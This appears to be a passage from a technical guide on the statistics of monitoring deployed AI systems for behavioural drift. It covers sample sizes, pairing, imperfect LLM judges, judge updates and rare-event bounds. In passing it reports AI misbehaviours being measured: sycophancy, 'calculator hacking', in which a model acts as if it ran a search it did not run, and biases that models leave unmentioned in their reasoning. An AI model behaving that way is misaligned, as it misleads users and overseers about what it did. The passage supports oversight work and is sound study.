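Suppose the failure rate in the running example doubles from 5% to 10%. The two variances are 0.0475 and 0.09, which add up to 0.1375, and the squared change is 0.0025. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 replies per period. At 100 replies a day, that takes about four days.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, independent replies, an error-free evaluator, a single comparison planned in advance, and a change that happens exactly between the two periods. The last column shows how long the second period must be if the tester knows the old rate exactly.

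| Failure rate before and after | Replies per period | Days per period | Expected failures before and after | Days if the old rate is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 196 | 2 | 20 and 39 | 1 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 4 | 22 and 43 | 2 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 | 23 and 46 | 10 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 235 | 24 and 47 | 99 |

A probe that collects 100 replies a day can therefore detect the doubling of a common failure within a week. Detecting the doubling of a one-in-a-thousand failure would take most of a year after the change, and would also require 235 days of replies from before it.

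The expected number of failures is nearly the same in every row. To detect a doubling, a tester needs roughly 20 to 25 failures before the change and twice as many after it, and a rarer behaviour takes longer to produce them. Testers can shorten the wait by choosing questions that provoke the behaviour more often, but the measured rate is then less informative about ordinary use.

The results agree closely with published tables. For a rise from 10% to 20%, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 201 per group, compared with 196 here. The small difference comes from different approximations. A rise from 40% to 50% requires more, 389 per group in the same table, because yes-or-no scores vary most when the rate is near one half. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, also uses the normal distribution, although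 counts of failures follow a binomial one. This makes little difference with 20 or more expected failures per period, but the formula becomes unreliable with only two or three.

Detecting a change takes fewer replies when the old rate is known, because only the new replies then add sampling noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates the sample sizes for AI judges that reverse about 5% of their verdicts when they score the same items again. Detecting a reversal rate 5 percentage points above that level takes about 185 items, and detecting one 3 points above it takes 477. In practice the old rate is never known exactly, but a large baseline gives a close estimate. With the two-week baseline of 1,400 replies from the previous section, the running example needs about 230 new replies to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

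The assumption about timing matters too. If the change happens halfway through the second period, half of that period's replies come from the old version and the measured rise is half as large. A comparison designed for 80% power would then usually miss the change.

### What pairing saves

The table does not allow for pairing, the question-by-question comparison described in the previous section. Miller gives a sample-size formula for a paired design, in which each of *N* questions receives *K* replies per period:

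*N* = 2.8² × (ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*) / δ².

Here δ is the average change to detect, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of replies to the same question before and after the change, averaged over questions. ω² measures how much the true change varies from question to question. It is zero if the expected score on every question falls by 5 points, and large if the expected scores on a few questions fall sharply while the rest stay the same.

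In one of Miller's examples, each question's score does not vary between replies, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then lowers the variance by a third, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions instead of about 1,450.

Miller's examples use assumed variances. Wang measured the actual variances across many tests and pairs of models, and found that in paired comparisons, noise in the replies is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the replies. For two versions of a coding model that started from the same point in training, it was about one sixth of that from the replies. Averaging 36 answers per question for those two versions would reduce the total standard error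 to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

Wang's result is encouraging for probes, which compare a model with a later version of itself. If the model has not changed, every question has the same true failure rate in both periods, so question noise disappears and only reply noise remains.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb that when two models answer each question once, the variance of their paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*) per question, half the variance used in an unpaired analysis. If that held for the running example, pairing would shorten the detection time to about two days for a rise from 5% to 10%, and to about four months for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The saving could be smaller for a behaviour such as flattery, for the reasons given in the previous section.

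For single yes-or-no replies, McNemar's test compares paired answers using only the pairs that differ. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used it to look for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. The final stage tested each suspected bias on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. The running example would need 8 to 25 days per period to collect that many. The paper detected 52 biases, which shifted the models' decisions by 1.5 to 6.0 points.

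For 17 of the 52, however, the reported 95% interval includes zero. One likely reason is that the study calculated its intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sides of a comparison as independent and so loses the precision the test gained from pairing. A tester should use the paired data for both the test and the interval.

The question-by-question records kept for pairing also improve estimates of the reply noise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each. Noise estimates based on the spread of the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the spread of answers within each question. A tester who keeps only the daily failure rate therefore needs far longer to learn how noisy the probe is.

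### Repeated replies to the same question

The value of repeated replies depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two averages can be similar but need different confidence intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for the wider population but gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set.

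The same distinction applies to a behaviour probe. A tester may ask whether the deployed system now fails more often on these 50 false claims, or whether it fails more often on false claims of this kind. For the second question, 14 replies to one claim give much less information than one reply to each of 14 claims.

The design effect measures this loss. If each question has *m* replies, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

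where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same question. For pass-or-fail scores, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between questions. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would be equally informative.

In the earlier case, 40 of the 50 claims never fool the model and ten fool it half the time. The total variance is 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from differences between claims, so ρ is 0.44. One day gives two replies per claim and a design effect of 1.44, so 100 replies are equivalent to about 69 independent ones. A week gives 14 replies per claim and a design effect of 6.8, so 700 replies are equivalent to about 103. After a year, the 36,500 replies are equivalent to only about 112. More replies barely help after the first week, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 claims.

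Miller's figures for existing tests show that ρ varies between them. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, a design effect of about 3.5. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the naive one. Kaplan's paraphrases, six to a question, multiplied the variance by up to three, which corresponds to a ρ of up to about 0.4.

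An estimate of drift is less certain when the change varies between questions. Suppose the ten troublesome claims now fool the model every time and the other 40 still never do. The overall failure rate has risen from 10% to 20%. With unlimited replies, the tester would know this rise exactly for the 50 claims. As an estimate for similar claims, it would still have a standard error of 2.8 points, because another set of 50 might contain six troublesome claims or 14. If every claim had instead become 10 points more likely to fool the model, this extra uncertainty would disappear.

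Resampling by question is a simple way to account for all this without estimating ρ. The tester draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and includes all replies to each from both periods. The tester then calculates the average change, repeats the process many times (Kaplan uses 10,000 repetitions), and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual replies instead of whole questions would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple designs, where a formula gives the same answer, but it is useful when questions have unequal numbers of replies or several paraphrases.

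If the tester cares only about the fixed 50 claims, they keep every question and resample the replies within each question and period. This understates the noise when a question has only two replies, so it works better on a week of data than on a single day.

### More questions or more replies per question

A designer who can collect 100 replies a day can ask 100 questions once each, 50 questions twice each or 10 questions ten times each. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of one day's failure rate under each plan. In every set, a fifth of the questions are assumed to provoke failure half the time and the rest never to do so.

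| Plan | Error for these questions | Error for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 reply each | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 50 questions, 2 replies each | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 questions, 5 replies each | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 questions, 10 replies each | 2.2 | 6.7 |

Only the total number of replies matters when testing for a change on a fixed set of prompts. For a claim that extends beyond that set, more prompts are always better if adding them takes no extra resources. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a different measure, the difference between models' distributions of replies. When the number of replies is fixed and new prompts take no extra resources, the variance is lowest with one reply per prompt.

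Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key for checking the estimates. One plan asked each question three times. A second plan used a small pilot to decide where the next calls would help most, and used those calls on new questions until it had included all 200. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the second's, depending on the budget.

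Once every question had been used, Messing's plan added new wordings. At larger budgets, this halved the error compared with a plan that stopped after asking every question once in one wording. New wordings might matter more for a probe of flattery, where Parikh found that replacing one word shifted agreement by about 25 points. Messing also found that the choice of judge can add more variance than the questions do, which the next section covers.

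New questions are not free in a behaviour probe, because someone has to write each one and check that its answer is beyond dispute. If a new question costs as much as *c* replies, the best number of replies per question is

√(*c* × variance within questions / variance between questions).

In the running example, the variance within questions is 0.05 and the variance between them is 0.04. If writing a claim uses as much of the budget as collecting 100 replies, the best number of replies is about 11 per question in each comparison. The probe collects 14 replies per question in a week, so 50 claims are a reasonable choice for weekly comparisons. For comparisons between whole months, more claims would be better.

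Once the question set is fixed, the probe should ask every question in every period. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a random subset of a fixed question set, and the part due to differences between questions is zero when the subset includes every question. If the probe in the running example instead drew 25 of its 50 claims at random each day and asked each four times, the standard error for the fixed set would rise from 2.2 to 3.6 points.

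The tester can also collect more replies to some questions than to others. Under Neyman allocation, the number of replies to each question is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. *Position* (2025) proposes first collecting a few replies to every question to estimate the standard deviations, then dividing the remaining replies among the questions in proportion to them.

In the running example, the 40 claims that never fool the model have a standard deviation of zero, so the rule would give all 100 replies to the other ten. This would lower the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0. But if an update then made the model fail on one of the 40, the probe would never detect it. The rule is designed to measure the current rate precisely, while a probe is meant to detect changes in that rate. Two pilot replies per question would also miss most of the claims that the model fails on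 5% of the time.

As a compromise, the tester can ask about all 50 claims once a day and divide the other 50 replies among the ten variable ones. The standard error is then 1.3 points. The tester has to average the replies for each claim first and then average across claims. Otherwise, the ten claims with extra replies would dominate the failure rate.

### What a result of "no change" still allows

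A test that finds no significant change may have had too few replies to detect one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift when different models use them, found a difference of 0.009 after a step that removes ambiguity. With 172 items, its minimum detectable change was about 0.033. Detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items, so the study rightly does not conclude that the step has no effect. The 95% interval, from −0.014 to 0.033, includes zero but also effects more than three times as large as the observed difference.

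An equivalence bound shows how large a change remains plausible given such an interval. Kaplan defines it as the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% because it takes two tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out both a large rise and a large fall.

Suppose the running example finds 70 failures in 700 replies in each of two weeks. The difference is zero with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 90% interval is ±2.6 points (1.645 × 1.6). The data are therefore still consistent with a rise from 10% to about 12.6%. For two single days with ten failures each, the bound is 7 points, so a large change is possible even when the daily rates are identical. If the probe repeats its questions and the failures come from the ten troublesome claims, pairing narrows the weekly bound to about 2 points for those 50 claims.

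The bound also depends on the measured difference. If the second week has 84 failures instead of 70, the rise of 2 points is not significant, but the 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to +4.7 points. The bound is then 4.7 points, and reporting only that the probe found no significant change would be misleading.

How small a bound needs to be depends on the behaviour. If the measured failure rate is 1% in both weeks, the bound is about 0.9 points, so the true rate could still have nearly doubled. When a probe finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so this method does not work and the tester needs the exact limits described in the section on rare behaviours.

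The tester should set the acceptable margin before seeing the results, since a margin chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any result. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he did not formally fix it in advance. For an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged system has stayed within the margin, the margin must be about 2.9 standard errors. With a true failure rate of 10% and an unpaired comparison, the running example needs about 620 replies per period (six days) for a margin of 5 points and about 15,400 (154 days) for a margin of 1 point.

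## Scoring replies with a single evaluator

The waiting times in the previous section assume an evaluator that makes no mistakes. A real evaluator may be randomly inconsistent, giving different verdicts on the same reply. It may also be systematically biased, for example by always passing polite flattery, and its standards may change partway through a series if the provider updates it. Collecting more replies averages out random inconsistency but does not correct bias or a change in standards.

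### Random inconsistency

Setting a judge's temperature to zero does not make its verdicts repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers at temperature zero, and ran the comparison ten times. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs on average. All the disagreement came from ten pairs, on which two runs disagreed about a third of the time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The outcome differed on 21.2% of the prompts.

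The totals hardly changed. Gemini picked the same overall winner in all ten runs, and GPT-4.1's total score shifted by about one point. An inconsistent judge is therefore acceptable for a probe that reports a rate, but a tester who wants to act on a single flagged reply should score it several times.

If a judge flags a given reply with probability *q*, two scorings disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is twice the variance of one score. When Kaplan scored 600 replies twice, the labels disagreed on 1.5% of them, so the judge's randomness added about 0.0075 to the variance of each score. At a failure rate of 10%, the total variance is 0.09, and the judge's randomness accounts for about 8% of it. Scoring every reply twice would halve that share, lowering the total variance by only 4%. The sample sizes in the previous section already allow for this noise, because the variance of a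 pass-or-fail score depends only on the share of replies flagged.

Scores also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the same request to 25 judges across 880 items and compared each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement with itself when the wording was unchanged. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others. A tester should therefore set the scoring prompt at the start and treat any later edit as a change of judge.

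### Systematic bias

Judges can agree on which replies are better and still disagree widely about how good they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on its scale of 0 to 1,000. All 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. Correlation doesn't detect this gap because it ignores constant offsets. Averaging repeated scores from one judge made its results more stable but no more accurate.

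Messing measured how much this matters for a safety score. He collected answers from four leading models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 types of hazard, and kept 141 of the 144 answers. Three judges scored each answer as safe or unsafe, using several wordings of the scoring prompt and repeated calls. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly over whether borderline refusals were adequate.

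He then divided the variance of the overall safety score among its sources. Differences between the judges' averages contributed 43.8%, and disagreements about particular items another 16.7%. A further 12.4% arose because judges responded differently to the prompt's wording. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%.

A naive standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across items, leaves out the choice of judge. In the safety test and in a second test on political ideology, it was 53 to 70% too small, which means that the corrected error was two to three times as large. More items do not cure this. With *N* items and *M* judges, the main terms of the variance are

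σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(judges)/*M* + σ²(items × judges)/(*N* × *M*).

As *N* grows, the first and last terms shrink towards zero, while the middle one stays the same.

More data can even make the result more misleading. Messing used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the replies of two anonymous models, and took the average over three judges and five prompt wordings as the target. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the target reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that one judge's result. In the running example, a year of replies at a 10% failure rate would give an interval of about ±0.3 percentage points, which would not account for differences between judges.

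Three judges are too few to estimate the individual shares precisely, although the combined share of the three judge-related terms stayed between 68 and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. His corrected intervals also allow for judges he did not test, so they are too wide for someone interested only in the average of a fixed panel. The analysis cannot identify the most accurate judge, because that requires human labels or answers known to be right.

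### Measuring a level or a change

In Kaplan's drift study, the classifier that scored the replies contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons on self-interest. Kaplan measured this share by having the same classifier score the same replies again, which captures only random inconsistency. The result is therefore consistent with Messing, who also found that repeated calls contributed very little.

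Messing estimates the share of answers that are safe, so the result depends on how strict the judge is. But Kaplan estimates the change in scores when one judge rates answers to the same questions before and after, so any constant bias cancels.

Kaplan makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots, but errors outside them matter too. Let sensitivity (*Se*) be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity (*Sp*) the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the flagged rate *f* combines correct flags and false ones:

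*f* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*).

If neither *Se* nor *Sp* changes, subtracting the earlier rate from the later one gives

*f*₂ − *f*₁ = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

The constant part of the judge's error cancels out, but its errors still shrink the measured change. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the measured change is 78% of the real one. A rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 5.9% to 9.8%, and detecting it takes about 740 replies per period instead of the 430 needed with an error-free judge. The running example would need more than seven days instead of four. A null test cannot reveal the shrinkage, because it contains no real change to shrink.

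Kaplan's classifier of medical advice, for example, passed every correct answer in a check on 200 questions but flagged only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. At the 75% dose without reasoning, the recorded rate of harmful advice was 42%. The true rate would be about 55% if these answers were as hard to classify as those in the check.

The cancellation also fails if an update changes how easy the failures are to recognise. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, but the new failures are subtler and sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The flagged rate then falls from 9.8% to 9.0%, and the probe wrongly shows an improvement. *PromptOps* (2026) includes this problem in its definition of "judge drift", in which a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it scores change. Messing's analysis leaves out interactions between the tested model and the judge, so it doesn't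 cover this problem.

A smaller version of the problem affected some of Kaplan's results. His classifier assigned a category even to replies in which the model misunderstood the question, for instance by answering about the user's situation instead of its own. Excluding those replies left the main findings intact, but three marginal results were no longer significant, including a 6-point effect of training on risky financial advice.

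### Correcting the flagged rate

A tester who needs the level itself can rearrange the formula for the flagged rate to recover the true one:

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 4% of replies and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 98%, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.78, or 2.6%. If its specificity is 96%, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would wrongly flag 4% of replies even if there were no failures. Sensitivity matters less here. At a specificity of 98%, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% lowers the corrected rate only from 2.6% to 2.3%.

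A single agreement figure cannot replace these two rates. If 4% of replies fail, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human rater 96% of the time. Kaplan's classifier also agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but this figure is more informative because he chose the sample to include every kind of answer.

Testers can only estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity. If they estimate a specificity of 98% from 100 replies that people labelled acceptable, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so they can't reliably distinguish 98% from 96%. Two papers analyse the effects of this uncertainty.

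### Estimating a rate with an imperfect judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take the correction from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests and add a confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of replies scored only by the judge, *m*₀ the number of acceptable replies labelled by people, and *m*₁ the number of failures labelled by people. The published interval also adds one or two imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves it for small samples.

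In the running example, suppose the judge flags 4% of the 1,400 replies in a two-week baseline, again with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the tester knew those two rates exactly, the corrected failure rate of 2.6% would have a standard error of 0.7 points, assuming the replies are independent. If the tester instead estimated the two rates from 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled acceptable replies, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

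Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels between the two groups suggests about 25 failures and 175 acceptable replies here, because most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. This split lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. Unlimited judge-scored replies would lower it only to 1.3.

At a true failure rate of 2.6%, raters would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen replies to find 25 failures. Reading only the replies that the judge flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out the failures the judge missed and make its sensitivity look perfect.

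A tester could instead instruct a model to misbehave, but people would still have to label the results. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) collected replies written under instructions to be sycophantic, encourage dependence or invent memories. An automatic judge found the intended behaviour in only 61% of them. Staged failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the judge look more sensitive than it is.

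Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations of a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracy levels, each with 1,000 judge-scored answers and 200 human labels. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error offset each other. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

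They also estimated how often each of six models won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The correction reduced the bias for every model, and 95 to 99% of the intervals contained the true value. But the intervals were wide, at roughly ±9 to ±13 points.

The failure rate could also be estimated directly from human labels, without a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of labels, assuming unlimited judge-scored replies. For a failure rate of 10%, their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on failures and acceptable replies must be right about 93% of the time to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to do this, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

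Lee and colleagues' comparison covers a single measurement, but a probe repeats its measurement every day. One labelled set can correct the judge's scores for as long as the judge stays the same, whereas human-only scoring needs new labels each time. Repeated measurement therefore favours the judge more than their comparison does.

The correction also remains unbiased if the true failure rate changes after people have labelled the replies. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's rate. In the running example, if the true rate was 5% at the time of labelling, the judge flagged 5.9%, so the adjustment is −0.9 points. If the true rate later rises to 10%, the judge flags 9.8% and the adjusted estimate is 8.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 10%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

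### Showing that failures stay below a limit

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same two error rates to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. They calculate the share of replies the judge would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the tolerance, then subtract a margin for uncertainty in the judge's scores and its estimated error rates. The model passes only if the judge flags a smaller share than this limit.

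With the same judge, 1,400 replies, and 25 and 175 human labels, a tolerance of 10% corresponds to a flagged rate of 9.8%. Keeping the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5% requires a margin of 2.4 points, so the limit on the flagged rate is 7.4%. A model with 4% of its replies flagged passes easily. With a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 3.8%, and the same model narrowly fails even though its corrected rate is 2.6%.

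Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three public datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, with open-weight Llama models as judges. It kept wrong passes to about 5%. It detected safe models more often than a test that used the human labels alone when the judges were good, and less often when they were poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than either test, but all the practical methods did worse than a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap".

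The two papers' findings on prediction-powered inference are compatible. The method makes good use of labels from the same period as the judge's scores, but the correction is safer when the labels are older than the data, as they usually are in a continuous probe.

Feng and colleagues' condition for preferring the judge becomes stricter when the true failure rate is far below the tolerance. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the true failure rate is 5% and the tolerance is 10%, a test using only a random sample of human labels is more powerful. They also warn against choosing the best of several judges on the same labels that will later estimate its errors, because this makes the chosen judge look more accurate than it is.

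### More than one evaluator

Using several judges reduces the part of the error that adding items does not. Messing projects that scoring the 141 safety items with three judges and three prompt wordings would lower the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeated calls would cost 120 times as much as the single-judge, single-wording design and lower the error by only another 5%. With the original budget, replacing some items with additional judges lowers the error by 9%.

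Averaging the judges' scores is safer than flagging a reply whenever any one judge flags it. Shin compared a frontier AI judge with a small model built to detect behaviour, on 720 replies, 225 of which showed the unwanted behaviour. The two often erred on different replies, so combining them could catch more failures. The table gives Shin's results for each rule and the number of replies each would need to detect a rise in the true failure rate from 5% to 10%.

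| Rule for flagging a reply | Failures flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | Replies needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 71.6% | 0.4% | about 670 |
| Either evaluator flags | 88.0% | 25.3% | about 3,350 |
| Both evaluators flag | 50.7% | none of 495 | about 890 |

Flagging a reply when either evaluator marks it as a failure finds the most failures, but the probe then takes about five times as long to detect drift because false flags obscure the change. The rule is useful when people will read every flagged reply anyway. Shin's reference labels came from another automatic judge, so the percentages measure agreement with that judge and may overstate the frontier judge's accuracy.

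For a small probe, a second judge is most useful as an occasional check. Kaplan rescored stored replies with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a seven-point scale. The model confirmed every difference in self-interest that the classifier had found between harmful and correct training, but missed a change in harmful requests in Qwen with reasoning on. It also found a few small changes that the classifier had missed. In the running example, a judge from another developer could score 100 of the week's 700 replies, which would add about 14% to the number of judge calls. If only one judge's rate changes, people should read the replies the two judges disagree on before the tester reports drift.

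### When the judge is updated

A tester can ask for a fixed version of a judge, but the version's name may not identify exactly what is running. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) explains that services offering many companies' models can send requests for the same model to different providers. Some providers may store the model's weights less precisely, and by default the service may switch between providers without notice. The paper therefore fixes the provider as well as the model, turns off automatic switching and records which provider answered each request.

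A tester can lose access to an evaluator model even after fixing its version. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored all the Portuguese essays, but the provider restricted access to it as a "legacy" model before the English part of the study began. Testers can avoid this by running an open-weight evaluator on their own hardware, though they have to pay for that hardware.

Replacing a judge with its successor can look like drift in the model being probed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, and in every pair the average score changed more than chance would explain, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while detecting the smallest took about 100. A behaviour probe that uses pass-or-fail verdicts would usually need a larger set, because a verdict carries less information than a score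 out of 1,000.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to tell a change in the judge from a change in the deployed system. The monitor keeps 200 replies with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five new replies. The anchors and their labels never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. If the new replies and the anchors both trigger alarms within a fixed window, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

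Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a simulated stream. The new judge raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed the change to the deployed system. On the first dataset, the median delay before the alarm was about 500 replies, or five days in the running example. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 replies, the detection rate fell to 7%.

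Li's main alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have triggered it, which made that test easier than it looks. Li therefore also gave the original judge stricter instructions, which lowered most scores and could make a healthy system appear worse. With a window of 300 replies, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

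In half of those runs the system had also got worse, but the intended verdict was still to blame the judge, because a tester cannot tell from a changed judge's scores what the system has done. To find out, the tester has to rescore the stored baseline with the new judge. Rescoring the running example's 1,400 baseline replies would cost about $2.20 at the price Li reports for a strong judge, $0.00156 per call. The new judge has its own sensitivity and specificity, so the tester also has to rescore the human-labelled set with it before correcting its rates.

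## Rare behaviours and sparse detections

The sample sizes given earlier assume 20 or more failures per period, but a small probe of a rare behaviour may go months without a failure, even with a perfect evaluator. This is one form of sparse detection. In the other, failures are common enough to count, but the overall failure rate barely moves because only a few questions have changed. Rare failures call for more replies or better-chosen ones. When only a few questions change, the replies already collected may be enough if the tester analyses them differently.

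### The chance of seeing a failure at all

If a reply fails with probability *p*, it passes with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent replies all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of replies, the 100 daily replies in the running example have a 9.5% chance of including it, so it appears on about one day in ten. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 2,995 replies, or 30 days.

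A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear in the probes about once in 1,000 days, and it would take more than eight years to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet in a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would occur about 100 times a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 2,500 times a day.

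Seeing a failure once is also much easier than measuring its rate. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 1-in-100,000 behaviour needs a sample of around a million replies. That sample would contain about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about a third of its value. The running example would take 27 years to collect a million replies.

OpenAI has published some real rates of this size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. After the release of GPT-5.4, graders found this in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations. A probe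 that drew 100 such conversations a day would find it about once a month.

The simulation had predicted 1.7 per 100,000, a 21-fold underestimate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

They also committed in advance to a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate requires about 100,000 replies. Even very large samples can miss rarer behaviours. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is 9.5%, the same as for a 0.1% behaviour in one day of the running example.

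### What zero failures rule out

When no reply fails, the tester can find the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The upper 95% limit is therefore about

*p* = 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Replies without a failure | Time in the running example | Upper limit on the failure rate |
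|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 3% |
| 700 | 1 week | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 30 days | 0.1% |
| 36,500 | 1 year | 0.008% |

The limit also bounds the change between two periods. If neither of two weeks contains a failure, the rate cannot have risen by more than the second week's rate, so the equivalence bound is 0.43 percentage points. The limit is higher if the judge misses some failures. If it catches 80% of them, the rule becomes 3.75/*n*.

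The same reasoning works for small counts. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three, so one failure in 3,000 replies is compatible with any rate up to about 0.16%.

These limits apply only to the 50 claims in the probe. For false claims in general, the relevant sample size is closer to 50 than to 3,000. If the model always failed on 6% of such claims, a random set of 50 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them, and collecting more replies to that set would not reveal the problem.

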